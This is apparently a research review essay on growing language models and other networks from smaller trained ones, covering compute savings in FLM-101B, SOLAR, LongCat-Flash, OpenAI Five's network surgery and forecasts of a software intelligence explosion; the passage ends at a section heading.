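| Source → target | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 417M → over 3 times the size | Not specified | Still better than from scratch at the end |
| 1.4B → 4.6B | 1.5× depth, 1.5× width | Ahead for about the first third of training |
| 3B → 7.1B | 1.5× depth, 1.25× width | Slightly worse at the end |
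| 4.5B → 9B | 2× depth | Matched from-scratch training with about 40% less compute |

Among the tests whose source model had more than a billion parameters, growth clearly helped only in the last, which was also the only one that left the width unchanged. This agrees with the later comparisons in which adding depth worked better than adding width.

The 40% saving excludes the compute used to train the smaller model. If that 4.5-billion-parameter model was also trained on 300 billion tokens, its training took half as much compute as the 9-billion-parameter baseline. The total would then be 60% + 50% = 110% of the baseline's compute, so growth would have saved compute only for a laboratory that already had the smaller model.

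These tests also used far less compute than Gopher. Training the 7.1-billion-parameter model from scratch took 1.28 × 10²² operations, and by the usual formula the 9-billion-parameter baseline took about 1.6 × 10²². Gopher took 6.3 × 10²³, or 39 times as much as that baseline. The relative gains had already shrunk between 417 million parameters and a few billion, so the team had little reason to expect a large saving at 280 billion parameters.

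Rae and colleagues also tried filling the new parts with fresh random weights, with weights drawn from the same distribution as the trained ones, and with very small weights that almost preserved the source's function. All three did clearly worse than training from scratch, and the trained matrices showed that the network had not integrated the new weights with the old. This is further evidence that what fills the new parts matters more than a low starting loss.

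### FLM-101B and its trillion-parameter successor

Two years later, a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used growth for its main model. *FLM-101B* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes training a 101-billion-parameter model in English and Chinese for about $100,000 on 192 graphics processors. The team grew the model twice, each time using masks to preserve the function it computed. The last column below gives compute in units of 10²¹ operations, calculated from the model sizes and token counts.

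| Parameters | Tokens | Days | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16B | 245B | 9.6 | 23.6 |
| 51B | 40B | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| 101B | 27B | 6.5 | 16.1 |

The three stages took 21.5 days. Li's team estimated that a 101-billion-parameter model would have taken 76.7 days to process the same tokens, a time saving of 72%. Like the savings from late growth discussed earlier, this figure depends only on the model sizes and the schedule. The team considered a direct comparison impractical at this scale.

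The run shows that training can remain stable through two large growth steps. The loss also fell faster after each step, as expected of a larger model. But the full-sized model trained on only 0.26 tokens per parameter, which left little training to make use of its extra capacity. The same total compute could have trained a model of about 21 billion parameters on 415 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter.

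Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama gives a rough idea of what a smaller model could achieve with that compute. It used about 50 × 10²¹ operations, close to FLM-101B's total of 53 × 10²¹, and averaged 49.7 on four English tests, compared with 43.9 for FLM-101B. The comparison is unfair to FLM-101B because nearly half of its training data was Chinese. If we count only the English share, FLM-101B used 57% as much compute as Llama.

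On one of those tests, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, FLM-101B scored 28.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A version of the 16-billion-parameter model it was grown from scored 44.5% after extra factual training, so better data helped far more on this test than a sixfold increase in size.

The same group then trained a model ten times larger. In *52B to 1T*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) grew a 52-billion-parameter model to 102 billion parameters and then to 1.08 trillion. The first stage used 2 trillion tokens, the second 300 billion and the third 15.7 billion, or about one token for every 70 parameters. Training did not diverge after the last expansion, which increased the model's size more than tenfold, though the team started that stage with a learning rate 55 times lower than the first stage's.

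They measured how much each layer changed its input and preferred to copy the layers that changed it least, which were mostly near the middle of the network. They lacked the resources to train a from-scratch baseline or run a full set of benchmarks for the largest model. The project shows that an extreme growth step is technically possible, but it remains unclear whether the step was worth taking.

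### SOLAR and other enlarged open models

Other developers have used growth more modestly, to enlarge a finished model by 20% to 50%. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) at the Korean company Upstage popularized depth up-scaling in *SOLAR 10.7B*. They duplicated Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers, removed the last 8 layers from the original and the first 8 from the copy, and stacked the copy on top of the original. The new model's 48 layers are the old layers 1 to 24 followed by 9 to 32.

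Plain stacking would send the output of layer 32 into layer 1. Here the output of layer 24 goes into layer 9, which was trained on the output of layer 8. Kim's team reasoned that this smaller mismatch would be easier to repair. Performance still fell at first but recovered quickly with further training.

The enlarged model averaged 66.0 on six tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. More than half of the difference comes from one test of math word problems, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. The new training data could easily have caused such an uneven gain. Kim and colleagues did not compare their model with a Mistral 7B trained further on the same data, or with a 10.7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

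*Kanana* (2025), a report on models from the Korean company Kakao, describes training models of 8 and 26.8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, enlarging them to 9.8 and 32.5 billion parameters, and training each on another 200 billion tokens. The average score on six tests rose from 57.4 to 60.1 for the smaller model and from 67.0 to 69.2 for the larger.

Kakao's team reports using 11.06% less compute than training both larger models from scratch would take. Multiplying each model's size by its number of training tokens gives exactly this figure if the from-scratch models train on 3 trillion tokens. The calculation rightly includes the compute used to train the source models, but it assumes that the from-scratch models would have been no better than the grown ones, which nobody tested.

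The extra data may also explain some of the improvement in scores. Half of the additional 200 billion tokens came from a high-quality mixture, and the first 300 billion tokens of that mixture had already raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 10.6 points. The team did not train the original models on the additional tokens, so the contribution of the new layers is unknown.

The method has spread to several other projects:

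- *XMainframe* (2024) applies Upstage's recipe to a 7-billion-parameter coding model, dropping 6 layers at each side of the join, to make a 10.5-billion-parameter model for old mainframe software.
- *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) describes enlarging Llama 3 70B to 102 billion parameters. Its developers used LLaMA-Pro, which inserts copied layers that initially add nothing, and then widened the model with masks.
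- *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes a larger jump, from 2.6 to 12.7 billion parameters. The developers widened the model with HyperCloning and then added layers with LLaMA-Pro.
- *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes choosing which layers of an 8-billion-parameter model to duplicate by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The enlarged model performed about as well as its source before any further training.

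Before using growth, the Japanese company Preferred Networks tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model. According to *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), the model kept a lower training loss when it started from a smaller model's weights than when it started from random weights. The developers acknowledge that the advantage of such methods usually shrinks or reverses as training continues, but they expected growth to help on balance because training long enough to lose the advantage takes so much compute.

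### LongCat-Flash

The largest published run to combine growth with trillions of tokens of later training produced LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Meituan. It has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for each token. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan first trained a 14-layer model on "tens of billions of tokens", stacked two copies to make 28 layers, then continued training on about 20 trillion tokens.

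The learning-rate schedule also continued through the growth step, so the source was an early checkpoint with a high learning rate. This avoided the problem of restarting a finished model.

The cheap early phase saved almost nothing by itself. Suppose it lasted for 50 billion tokens. A 14-layer model takes about half as much compute per token as a 28-layer one, so this phase saved as much compute as training the full model on 25 billion tokens. Compared with 20 trillion, that is

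25 billion / 20 trillion = 0.125%.

Even 100 billion tokens of early training would save only 0.25% of the compute. If growth saved a meaningful amount, it must have made the full-sized model learn faster or reach a lower loss.

Meituan's evidence for this is a comparison on a smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 6 billion active parameters. The stacked model's loss rose at first, then fell faster than that of a randomly initialized model and ended lower. Meituan says it saw the same pattern consistently in other experiments. It presents the comparison as a plot and doesn't estimate how much compute stacking saved in either the comparison or the main run.

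Earlier results suggest a wide range of possible savings from growth in LongCat-Flash's main training run. In the longest experiment in *Stacking Your Transformers*, growth saved 166 billion tokens, or 24%. Saving the same number of tokens would amount to less than 1% of LongCat-Flash's training. If growth instead saved the same percentage, a from-scratch model would have needed about 26 trillion tokens to match LongCat-Flash. The lower end of this range seems at least as plausible as the upper, because LongCat-Flash trained on roughly 740 tokens per active parameter, far beyond the range in which other scaling-law studies found growth helpful.

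Meituan's developers saw signs that training the smaller model for too long could make the larger one learn less from each token. This is consistent with saturation and may be why they stopped training the smaller model so early. For this run, the growth timing formula in *Stacking Your Transformers* gives about 13 billion tokens of training for the smaller model if we enter only the active parameters, and about 180 billion if we enter all of them. Meituan's choice falls in or near that range, but the formula was fitted to dense models.

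### Two reports from 2026

LightningLM, a mixture of experts with about 120 billion parameters, is unusual because its developer grew it to fit the available hardware. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing it from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters, through versions with 5 and 9 billion, on single machines with eight graphics processors. In the final stage, the expert weights stayed compressed, and training adjusted 2.3 billion parameters in small matrices added on top. Shravan calls the work an experience report. It gives a final training loss of 1.78 but no benchmark scores or matched from-scratch run, so readers can't tell how much growth helped.

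The report is more useful for its account of failures. Shravan found that the most expensive mistakes gave no obvious sign of trouble. The enlarged model loaded normally and had a believable loss, although the conversion had broken something the trained parts depended on. Copied experts could also remain too similar, so Shravan reset part of each copy. Another technique, which periodically merged the small matrices into the main weights, had worked below a billion parameters but made training diverge at 120 billion. A laboratory that automates growth would need checks for such errors, since a sensible loss right after growth doesn't rule them out.

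*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter mixture of experts from Upstage. Only 5.7 billion of its parameters (2.3%) come from its predecessor, the 102-billion-parameter Solar Open 1. These include the token tables, some of the attention weights and one expert that processes every token. The developers gave the other 320 experts in each layer random weights because they feared that copies of Solar Open 1's 128 experts would stay too similar.

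One test on a model with 200 billion parameters changed only the starting weights. With weights transferred from a smaller trained model, the larger model reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, compared with 21.5 billion without them. This 41% saving was measured over less than 0.2% of the full run of about 12 trillion tokens. If the saving stayed at 8.9 billion tokens, it would be 0.07% of the full run.

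The grown model's advantage was still increasing when the comparison ended. The from-scratch model needed 1.15 times as many tokens to reach a loss of 2.6 and 1.7 times as many to reach 1.8. The final saving could therefore be much larger than 0.07%, but the test was too short to show whether the advantage would last or the grown model only learned faster at the start.

The changes that prevented fuller reuse also made training more efficient. On a 10-billion-parameter model, replacing most of the attention layers with a kind that needs less compute and removing the usual position signals cut the tokens needed to reach a given loss by 17%. With three smaller changes, the reduction would be about 22% if the gains multiply. A developer who kept the old architecture to reuse all its weights would lose these savings throughout later training and would need more compute to process long texts.

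### Rare in production or an open secret?

Mallik and colleagues say growth is largely absent from production pipelines, but Shravan calls it an "open secret" that many laboratories use without publishing the recipe. The two descriptions fit different groups of developers.

Growth is fairly common among companies that publish their methods. Examples from Upstage, Kakao, Preferred Networks and Meituan include small models and one of the largest open ones. Shravan's list adds several upcycled models and *Grove MoE* (2025), whose developers added new modules to pre-trained mixtures of experts and trained on about 400 billion tokens. (Shravan mistakenly describes its source as a dense model.) Most of these developers had a finished model and wanted a somewhat larger one without paying for another full training run.

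There is also good evidence that many large models start from random weights. In their report on FLM-101B, Li and colleagues noted that developers commonly train each size in a family independently, and cited Meta's Llama models. Upstage's developers write that, to their knowledge, every recent large model combining the two kinds of attention they use was trained from scratch, and they cite models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax. Upstage itself trained Solar Open 1 from scratch, two years after the success of SOLAR 10.7B.

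The evidence that growing models from smaller ones is an open secret at the leading American laboratories is weak. Shravan's main evidence is that OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs but withheld the method. OpenAI could have made this prediction by fitting a scaling law to the smaller models' results, without reusing their weights. DeepMind's Gopher tests are better evidence of interest in growth, but they are from 2021 and their results were mixed.

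None of these reports identifies a current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that started from a smaller model's weights. This is weak evidence that these companies don't use growth, because they publish few details of how they train their flagships. They could easily omit a short stacking phase like LongCat-Flash's from a public report, and outsiders could not detect it from the finished model's behaviour.

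## Projects that built each model from the last

The fullest public record of an American laboratory repeatedly reusing the same network's weights comes from OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent that beat the world champions in April 2019. Most of the experiments described so far grow a model once, or a few times in a planned order. A laboratory that built each model from the last would repeat the step many times and make changes it had not foreseen, so any damage could accumulate. OpenAI's developers carried one agent through about twenty such changes in ten months, then trained a fresh agent to see how much reusing the weights had hurt performance.

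### Surgery on OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five characters, called heroes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent that makes about 20,000 decisions for each hero in a match of about 45 minutes. The network played against itself and its older versions, and the optimizer raised the probability of actions that led to rewards.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why the network had to keep changing. The team improved its training setup and architecture, it gradually added parts of the game, and the game's publisher released new versions. Many of these changes altered the number of inputs or possible actions, so the old weight matrices no longer fitted. The team could not start training again after every change. It adopted the last new version of the game, for example, eight days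 before the championship match.

The team's solution, which they called surgery, was to edit the trained weights so that the new network played as well as the old one before training resumed. If only the architecture changed, they required

π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o,

where π is the policy, the function that turns what the agent observes into probabilities for its actions. This is Net2Net's function preservation, and the team widened ordinary layers by starting the new neurons' outgoing weights at zero.

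A new kind of observation breaks this rule, because the two networks no longer take the same input. The state of the game, s, is still the same, however, so the team applied the rule one step earlier:

π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s)),

where E is the program that converts the game state into numbers. Suppose a neuron reads two inputs, 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −1, so its sum is 5. If the team adds a timer as a third input with a weight of 0, the sum is still 5 whatever the timer shows. Training can then change the new weight if the timer proves useful.

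The network's core was harder to grow. It was an LSTM, a layer that keeps a memory by feeding its own output back in at the next time step. In August 2018 the team doubled it from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which raised the whole network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. They found no way to do this that exactly preserved the agent's play, because random new weights disturbed it and zeros left the new units identical to one another. They used small random weights, at the largest scale that didn't noticeably lower the agent's skill rating.

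New actions and rules had no exact solution either, so the team phased them in, slowly raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. The team had learned to do this from "buyback", an action that brings a dead hero back early, which a hand-written script had controlled until then. When the network took over buyback all at once, it used it badly. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone did the same, and its skill fell. With gradual changes, the team could stop when the rating dropped and try again more slowly.

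The training system created other complications. After each operation, the team kept the learning rate at zero for several hours while Adam's running averages adjusted to the new shapes. Old versions of the agent, which served as opponents in 20% of games, needed the same surgery, and a mistake would have left them permanently weaker.

The rule also made it difficult to remove anything. Obsolete observations stayed in the network as constants, and so did 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment. A team member debugging a failed surgery set those parameters to zero, and the edited agent won about 55% of its games against the unedited one, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

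Choosing by hand which weights to keep was laborious, so Raiman, Zhang and Dennison automated it in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019). Their tool traces which inputs reach which weights in the old and new networks, then compares the results. In a test that added 12 observations per hero, it carried over 98.68% of the parameters in 38 seconds on an ordinary computer.

In OpenAI Five, only the doubling of the LSTM was growth in the sense used for language models. All the later operations together added about 1% to the parameter count. The project therefore mainly provides evidence about reusing trained weights as the task changes, and much less about the compute saved by starting small.

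### Rerun, the fresh agent

In May 2019, after the championship, the team began training a new agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final architecture and the final version of the game. Rerun trained for two months.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights, then about 20 surgeries | Random weights, no surgery |
| Duration | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute for updating weights, petaflop/s-days | 770 | 150 |
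| Compute in operations | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |

Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it.

Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major surgeries, at two months each, would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this comparison naive because a team that had to restart each time would have made fewer changes. It also assumes that every restarted agent would have had to reach championship level, although a weaker one could have tested many of the early changes.

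Ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days are each enough for about five Reruns, so surgery saved time and compute only if the team would otherwise have trained more than five agents to full strength. If they had collected their changes and restarted every two months, they would have used about the same amount of both.

The figure of 770 is uncertain. It leaves out any training before the last complete restart and the machines that played the games, which cost more than those that updated the weights. Berner and colleagues advise readers to take it with "a large grain of salt". A higher true figure would raise the break-even point.

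The running total also leaves out something the team considered a major benefit: they always had a strong agent to test changes on. Some features of the game matter only to skilled players. With the inherited agent, the team could see soon after surgery whether the network used those features well, whereas a new agent would have needed weeks of training before they could tell.

Building each model from the last limited how skilled the final model became. OpenAI Five levelled off at a skill level that Rerun passed with a fifth of the compute, a problem Berner and colleagues leave for future work. Raiman and colleagues also list training after surgery "without scrambling transferred weights" as unsolved.

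Inheritance may not explain the whole gap between OpenAI Five and Rerun, because Rerun had other advantages. Its developers already knew which settings worked and gave it a simpler schedule. They had tested those settings on OpenAI Five, including during a rushed search for learning rates in the days before a tournament in August 2018. Nobody trained an agent with surgery but without the failed experiments, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

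In one case, the training a model inherited from earlier versions even helped. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that a hero drops on dying, so an enemy can pick it up. When the developers made it available from the start of a fresh run, the agent's skill began to fall, and it recovered only when they repeated the run with the item banned. OpenAI Five did not have this problem. It had received the item late, after its rewards had shifted fully from the individual hero to the team.

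Rerun could not have replaced the original project, because its settings and its version of the game came from those ten months. But the team could have developed the agent through surgery and then trained a new one from scratch for the championship, which would have added only about a fifth to the compute.

### A family of language models

Language models offer cleaner tests, because the task can stay fixed while the model grows. In *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion*, Yano, Takase and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model and doubled it three times, to 2, 4 and 8 billion. For each expansion, they used the version of bert2BERT that uses weights from the layer above. For comparison, they trained a model of each size from scratch on 40 tokens per parameter.

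Each grown model was trained with the compute it would have needed from scratch, minus the compute already used on its predecessors. The whole chain therefore takes as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter model alone, 15.4 × 10²¹ operations. Training all four models separately would take 20.4 × 10²¹, so the chain saves the 25% reported in the paper's headline.

This percentage follows from the planned model sizes and amounts of training data. If each model is g times larger than the last and trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, the smaller models take 1/g², 1/g⁴ and so on of the largest one's compute. Training every model separately then takes at most 1/(1 − 1/g²) times the largest model's compute, and the chain can save no more than 1/g² of that total. The limit is 25% when each model doubles in size and about 6% when it quadruples. In the experiment, the grown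 models were no worse than separately trained ones in average accuracy on seven tests.

| Model | Tokens, from scratch | Tokens, grown | Accuracy, from scratch | Accuracy, grown | Accuracy, grown with adjusted learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 80B | 60B | 55.0% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| 4B | 160B | 120B | 58.1% | 59.2% | 62.1% |
| 8B | 320B | 240B | 61.5% | 62.4% | 63.7% |

The savings again depend on whether the compute used to train the earlier models is counted. A laboratory that wants only the 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute to train the whole series as to train that model from scratch, and gets a slightly better model with almost the same perplexity on Wikipedia text (10.21 compared with 10.23). A laboratory that already has the 4-billion-parameter model can produce the 8-billion-parameter one with 25% less compute. Yano and colleagues report that the grown model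 reached the same training loss with 26% less compute. That figure probably excludes the earlier models, since the two 8-billion-parameter models ended training with such similar results.

The last column comes from a second chain. A learning rate of 0.0015 worked well for the smallest model but made the largest unstable, so the team lowered the peak rate step by step to 0.0003 as the model grew. This raised the compute saving to 31%. But the from-scratch models all used 0.0003, which was probably too low for the smaller ones, so the large gains at 2 and 4 billion parameters are partly due to tuning. The comparison at 8 billion is fairer because both models used the same peak rate at that size.

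The chain was also trained on more text, 460 billion tokens in total compared with 320 billion for the largest model trained alone. To test whether this explained the results, the team repeated the last stage with old text instead of new, which limited the chain to 320 billion different tokens. Average accuracy was 62.2%, nearly the same as with new text.

Each model finished its learning-rate schedule before the team grew it, so the chain tests three successive expansions of finished models. Accuracy shows no sign of the plateau that OpenAI Five reached. The conversation test scores hint at one after the team fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. The grown 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.21 and the from-scratch model 3.45, although growth had helped at 2 billion. But the capped-data version scored 3.41 and the adjusted-learning-rate version 3.96, so I think this is weak evidence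 of a plateau. The larger limitation is that the first model was trained on only 40 tokens per parameter. Finished commercial models are often trained on far more, and saturation should be worst in those models.

The grown models also behaved more like one another than the separately trained models did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, was 0.34 between the grown 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and 0.46 between the separately trained ones. This similarity helps with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or corrects it. The grown 8-billion-parameter model accepted 93% of tokens drafted by its predecessor and 87% of those from the separately trained model, and the higher acceptance rate made generation about 15% faster. Yano and colleagues expect that safety filters tuned for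 one model in such a family would need little adjustment for the next, but they did not test this.

### Chains of image models

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models Pre-Training*, report much larger savings for models that match images with text. Their main chain has four models with 15 to 389 million parameters. Only the smallest trains in the ordinary way, for 128 passes through the data. The other three train for 24, 18 and 15 passes, each starting from the previous model.

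Each larger model starts with its predecessor's weight matrices placed inside its own, random numbers in the remaining entries, and duplicated layers for added depth. Training also adds a small penalty when the larger model's internal features can't be mapped onto its predecessor's. This penalty is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, but here the large network learns from the small one instead of the usual reverse.

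The table below compares the chains with separate training. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ multiply-and-add steps. The two savings columns show how much the entire chain saves for someone who wants only the largest model, which is a stricter measure than the paper's headline figures. The final column gives the largest model's accuracy on ImageNet categories it was not specifically trained to recognize.

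| Models and data | All four, separately | All four, chain | Compute saved on largest | GPU time saved on largest | Accuracy of largest, separate → chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 3M images | 16.7 | 2.9 | 73% | 52% | 33.8% → 34.3% |
| Swin, 3M images | 14.3 | 2.7 | 65% | 38% | 36.8% → 37.1% |
| ViT, 13M images | 43.3 | 15.2 | 40% | 8% | 48.9% → 49.0% |

Unlike the language-model chain, these chains took less computation than training the largest model alone, even counting every predecessor. On the larger dataset, though, nearly all of the advantage disappears when measured in time on the graphics processors, because small models use the hardware less efficiently. The saving in time is 8%, and that figure matters more to anyone who wants the next model sooner.

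Part of the saving also comes from distillation rather than inherited weights. When Fan and colleagues trained the second-smallest model for 24 passes, it reached 26.5% accuracy from random weights, 28.0% with inherited weights alone, 29.3% with distillation alone and 30.2% with both. Copying neurons to add width sped up early training but lowered the final accuracy, so they used random weights for the added width instead.

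The paper claims that the chain becomes more efficient as it includes more models, with the speedup over separate training rising from 4.1 times for three models to 7.1 times for seven. Most of that rise occurs because separate training has to produce four more models, while the chain's total compute hardly changes. Adding intermediate models is therefore useful for a company that wants to sell every size, but it doesn't much reduce the compute needed to reach the largest one.

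Fan and colleagues leave to future work whether the same method would work for language models. They made dozens of passes through small datasets, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. Extrapolating to 2 billion image-text pairs, they expect a speedup of about 2.3 times for the whole family of models.

### When the next model has a different architecture

Surgery and growth operators work only if the new network has a place for the old weights. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) points out that this rules out many changes researchers want to make, such as moving from a network without memory to one with it. Weights also can't be transferred directly from a policy to a network that estimates the value of each action.

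Distillation avoids the problem because the new network copies the old one's behaviour. OpenAI adopted this approach in the project described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). According to Agarwal and colleagues, the robotics team rarely trained from scratch, and started each new policy by having it imitate the previous one. The best policies came from months of training, during which the team changed the architecture, the simulated environment and the training settings.

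Agarwal's team designed QDagger to train a student that surpasses its teacher. The student first learns from recorded games played by the teacher. It then plays for itself, and its loss combines the usual reinforcement-learning error with a penalty for deviating from the teacher, which shrinks to zero over time. In a test with a constant penalty, the student soon stopped improving, and without the reinforcement-learning term it only equalled the teacher.

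They tried the method on three kinds of task:

- On ten Atari games, they moved from a network with 3 convolutional layers to one with 15 and a newer learning algorithm. The student passed its teacher within 5 million frames of play. After 50 million it was nearly as good as the same network trained from scratch for 100 million.
- On a simulated running humanoid, the student led for the first 10 million steps. The network trained from scratch then caught up, and the two ended level.
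- On a simulator for steering stratospheric balloons, a student with memory beat a teacher that had trained for 40 days. But it did worse than simply continuing to train the teacher's own weights.

In the humanoid experiment, reusing the earlier model seems to have given a head start of fixed size, as in some of the long language-model runs. The balloon result suggests that reusing weights can transfer knowledge that imitation doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the teacher had trained on a wider region than the simulator covered, including conditions the student never saw.

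A student's quality depends on its teacher's habits as well as its teacher's score. Two teachers that played equally well produced students of different quality, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that a student can inherit biases and other unwanted traits. They also found that one of the humanoid agents got worse when trained past 15 million steps, perhaps because the network had lost some of its capacity to learn. A similar loss could have contributed to OpenAI Five's plateau, though nobody has tested this.

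### From a game in 2019 to language models

OpenAI Five used slightly more training compute than FLM-101B, a later growth experiment, but its network had only 159 million parameters and learned by playing. An agent trained this way produces its own training data, so a bad habit affects the games it learns from next, as the buyback episode showed. In pretraining, a language model's text stays the same however well it predicts, so an inherited weakness has one fewer way to persist.

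In language modeling, by contrast, Bu's grown model beat a fresh one that had the same amount of training at full size. Bu's source model had learned the same task as the target, on a single uninterrupted schedule, while OpenAI Five had done most of its training on outdated versions of the game. OpenAI Five's 98% loss rate against its fresh run is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a laboratory enlarges a language model and continues training it on similar text.

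OpenAI's 2019 project may be a better guide to the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In that stage, tasks change from month to month, the model generates its own data, and developers already start from an existing model. A laboratory that kept training one model through many rounds would face the same choice OpenAI did, between having a strong model available throughout and reaching higher peak performance.

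The break-even calculation also applies to language models, with different numbers. Inheriting weights helps most when a project changes much faster than a new training run can finish. Language-model developers can often test a change on small models and extrapolate, so they need fewer full-sized restarts and have less to gain from avoiding them. OpenAI could not do this for features that mattered only in expert play. Language-model developers also have more to lose if keeping the old weights means keeping the old architecture, as Upstage found with Solar Open 2.

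Occasionally training a new model from scratch is the only direct way for a laboratory to learn whether its inherited model has fallen behind. Rerun revealed a gap that was not visible in ten months of steadily rising skill ratings. Yano and colleagues made the same check at every size up to 8 billion parameters.

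## Successor training in models of an intelligence explosion

If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, every improvement in AI software would also make those systems better at research, so they could find the next improvement sooner. Forecasters call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion if it needs no additional computer chips. One objection is that a better training method doesn't improve a network that already exists. Using the method requires training a new one, which took about three months for a leading model in early 2025. If every round of self-improvement includes that wait, progress might never become very fast.

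In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it. Growing each model from the last could shorten this delay, and his calculations offer a way to estimate how much time growth would save by using less compute.

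### From five doublings to six

Davidson measures acceleration by N, the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Davidson roughly estimates N at 5, but it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

This assumes that progress would accelerate at all. In the simplest models, it does so only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* cites an estimate for image recognition of 1.4 software doublings per doubling of research, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, so acceleration is plausible but far from certain.

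Retraining adds a second step to each round, so for the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A laboratory can achieve this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable model with the same compute. The pace of progress then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest. If the pace would double after only one software doubling without retraining, it would need two with retraining.

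The calculation assumes that halving the compute halves the training time. This is true only if a shorter run can still use all the chips in parallel, and Davidson warns that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more. Growth might help, because a stacked model that reaches its target loss on fewer tokens also needs fewer training steps at the same batch size.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* tests the same adjustment in a larger model by replacing N with N + 1. The probability that AI makes at least three years of progress (at recent rates) within one year is 57% with the adjustment and 56% without it. For ten years of progress in one year, the figures are 19% and 17%. These small increases may be sampling noise, or they may arise because the adjustment also makes progress slow more gradually once software approaches its limits.

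The parameters help explain why the adjustment matters so little. In that model, each software doubling multiplies the time needed for the next by

2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

Here r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, and p is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. With the median values of r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the exponent is −0.05. The pace then takes 20 software doublings to double, so one extra doubling makes little difference. Elsewhere in the same report, however, Forethought gives 5 as its rough median for N.

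### A toy model with inheritance built in

Davidson also built a simulation that starts with a newly trained AI able to do all AI research. Training it took 10²⁹ operations over 100 days. Half of the same computers' time then goes to finding better algorithms and half to further training. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every improvement takes effect immediately. Both versions run until capabilities become infinite, which stands in for whatever limit capabilities would reach in reality.

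| N | Months to endpoint, no retraining | With retraining, 100-day initial run | With retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in this simulation, compared with 20% longer in the first calculation. Davidson attributes the difference to the simulation's assumption that AI research becomes automated suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In the first calculation, laboratories have been shortening their training runs all along. The division of compute also contributes, since halving the research compute in the version without retraining would by itself lengthen the explosion from 5 months to 10.

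The simulation measures an AI's ability by its cumulative training compute, with each operation weighted by the efficiency of the algorithms in use at the time. This total grows from 1 × 10²⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 13 × 10²⁹ after 200. (Davidson writes that it increases a hundredfold by day 200, but the table shows a thirteenfold increase.) Because the total never resets, every new model gets full credit for its predecessors' training. In practice, that would mean continuing from their weights without losing anything, so the simulation already assumes something like perfect growth.

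Davidson mentions that the researcher Ege Erdil made a version in which new models must start from scratch, but gives no results from it. To see how the two assumptions differ, suppose algorithms have become four times as efficient since the original 100-day run, and a laboratory wants a model with twice the effective training. With a running total, this takes 25 more days, which add the equivalent of another 100 days of the original training. Starting from scratch takes 50 days, because the first 25 only reproduce the existing model.

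If a successor needs k times as much effective training as its predecessor, full inheritance saves 1/k of the run. It saves half the run when the successor needs twice the training and a tenth when it needs ten times as much, so inheritance saves a smaller share when each model is further ahead of the last.

Experimental results conflict on whether real networks keep full credit. Yano and colleagues trained a family of language models in which each model needed four times as much compute as the last. Starting each model from its predecessor saved 25% of the compute, exactly the 1/k that full credit implies, with no loss of average accuracy. But Liew and Kato's fitted laws imply at most about 30% credit for their longest-trained source model.

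### What a 1.55-fold speedup is worth

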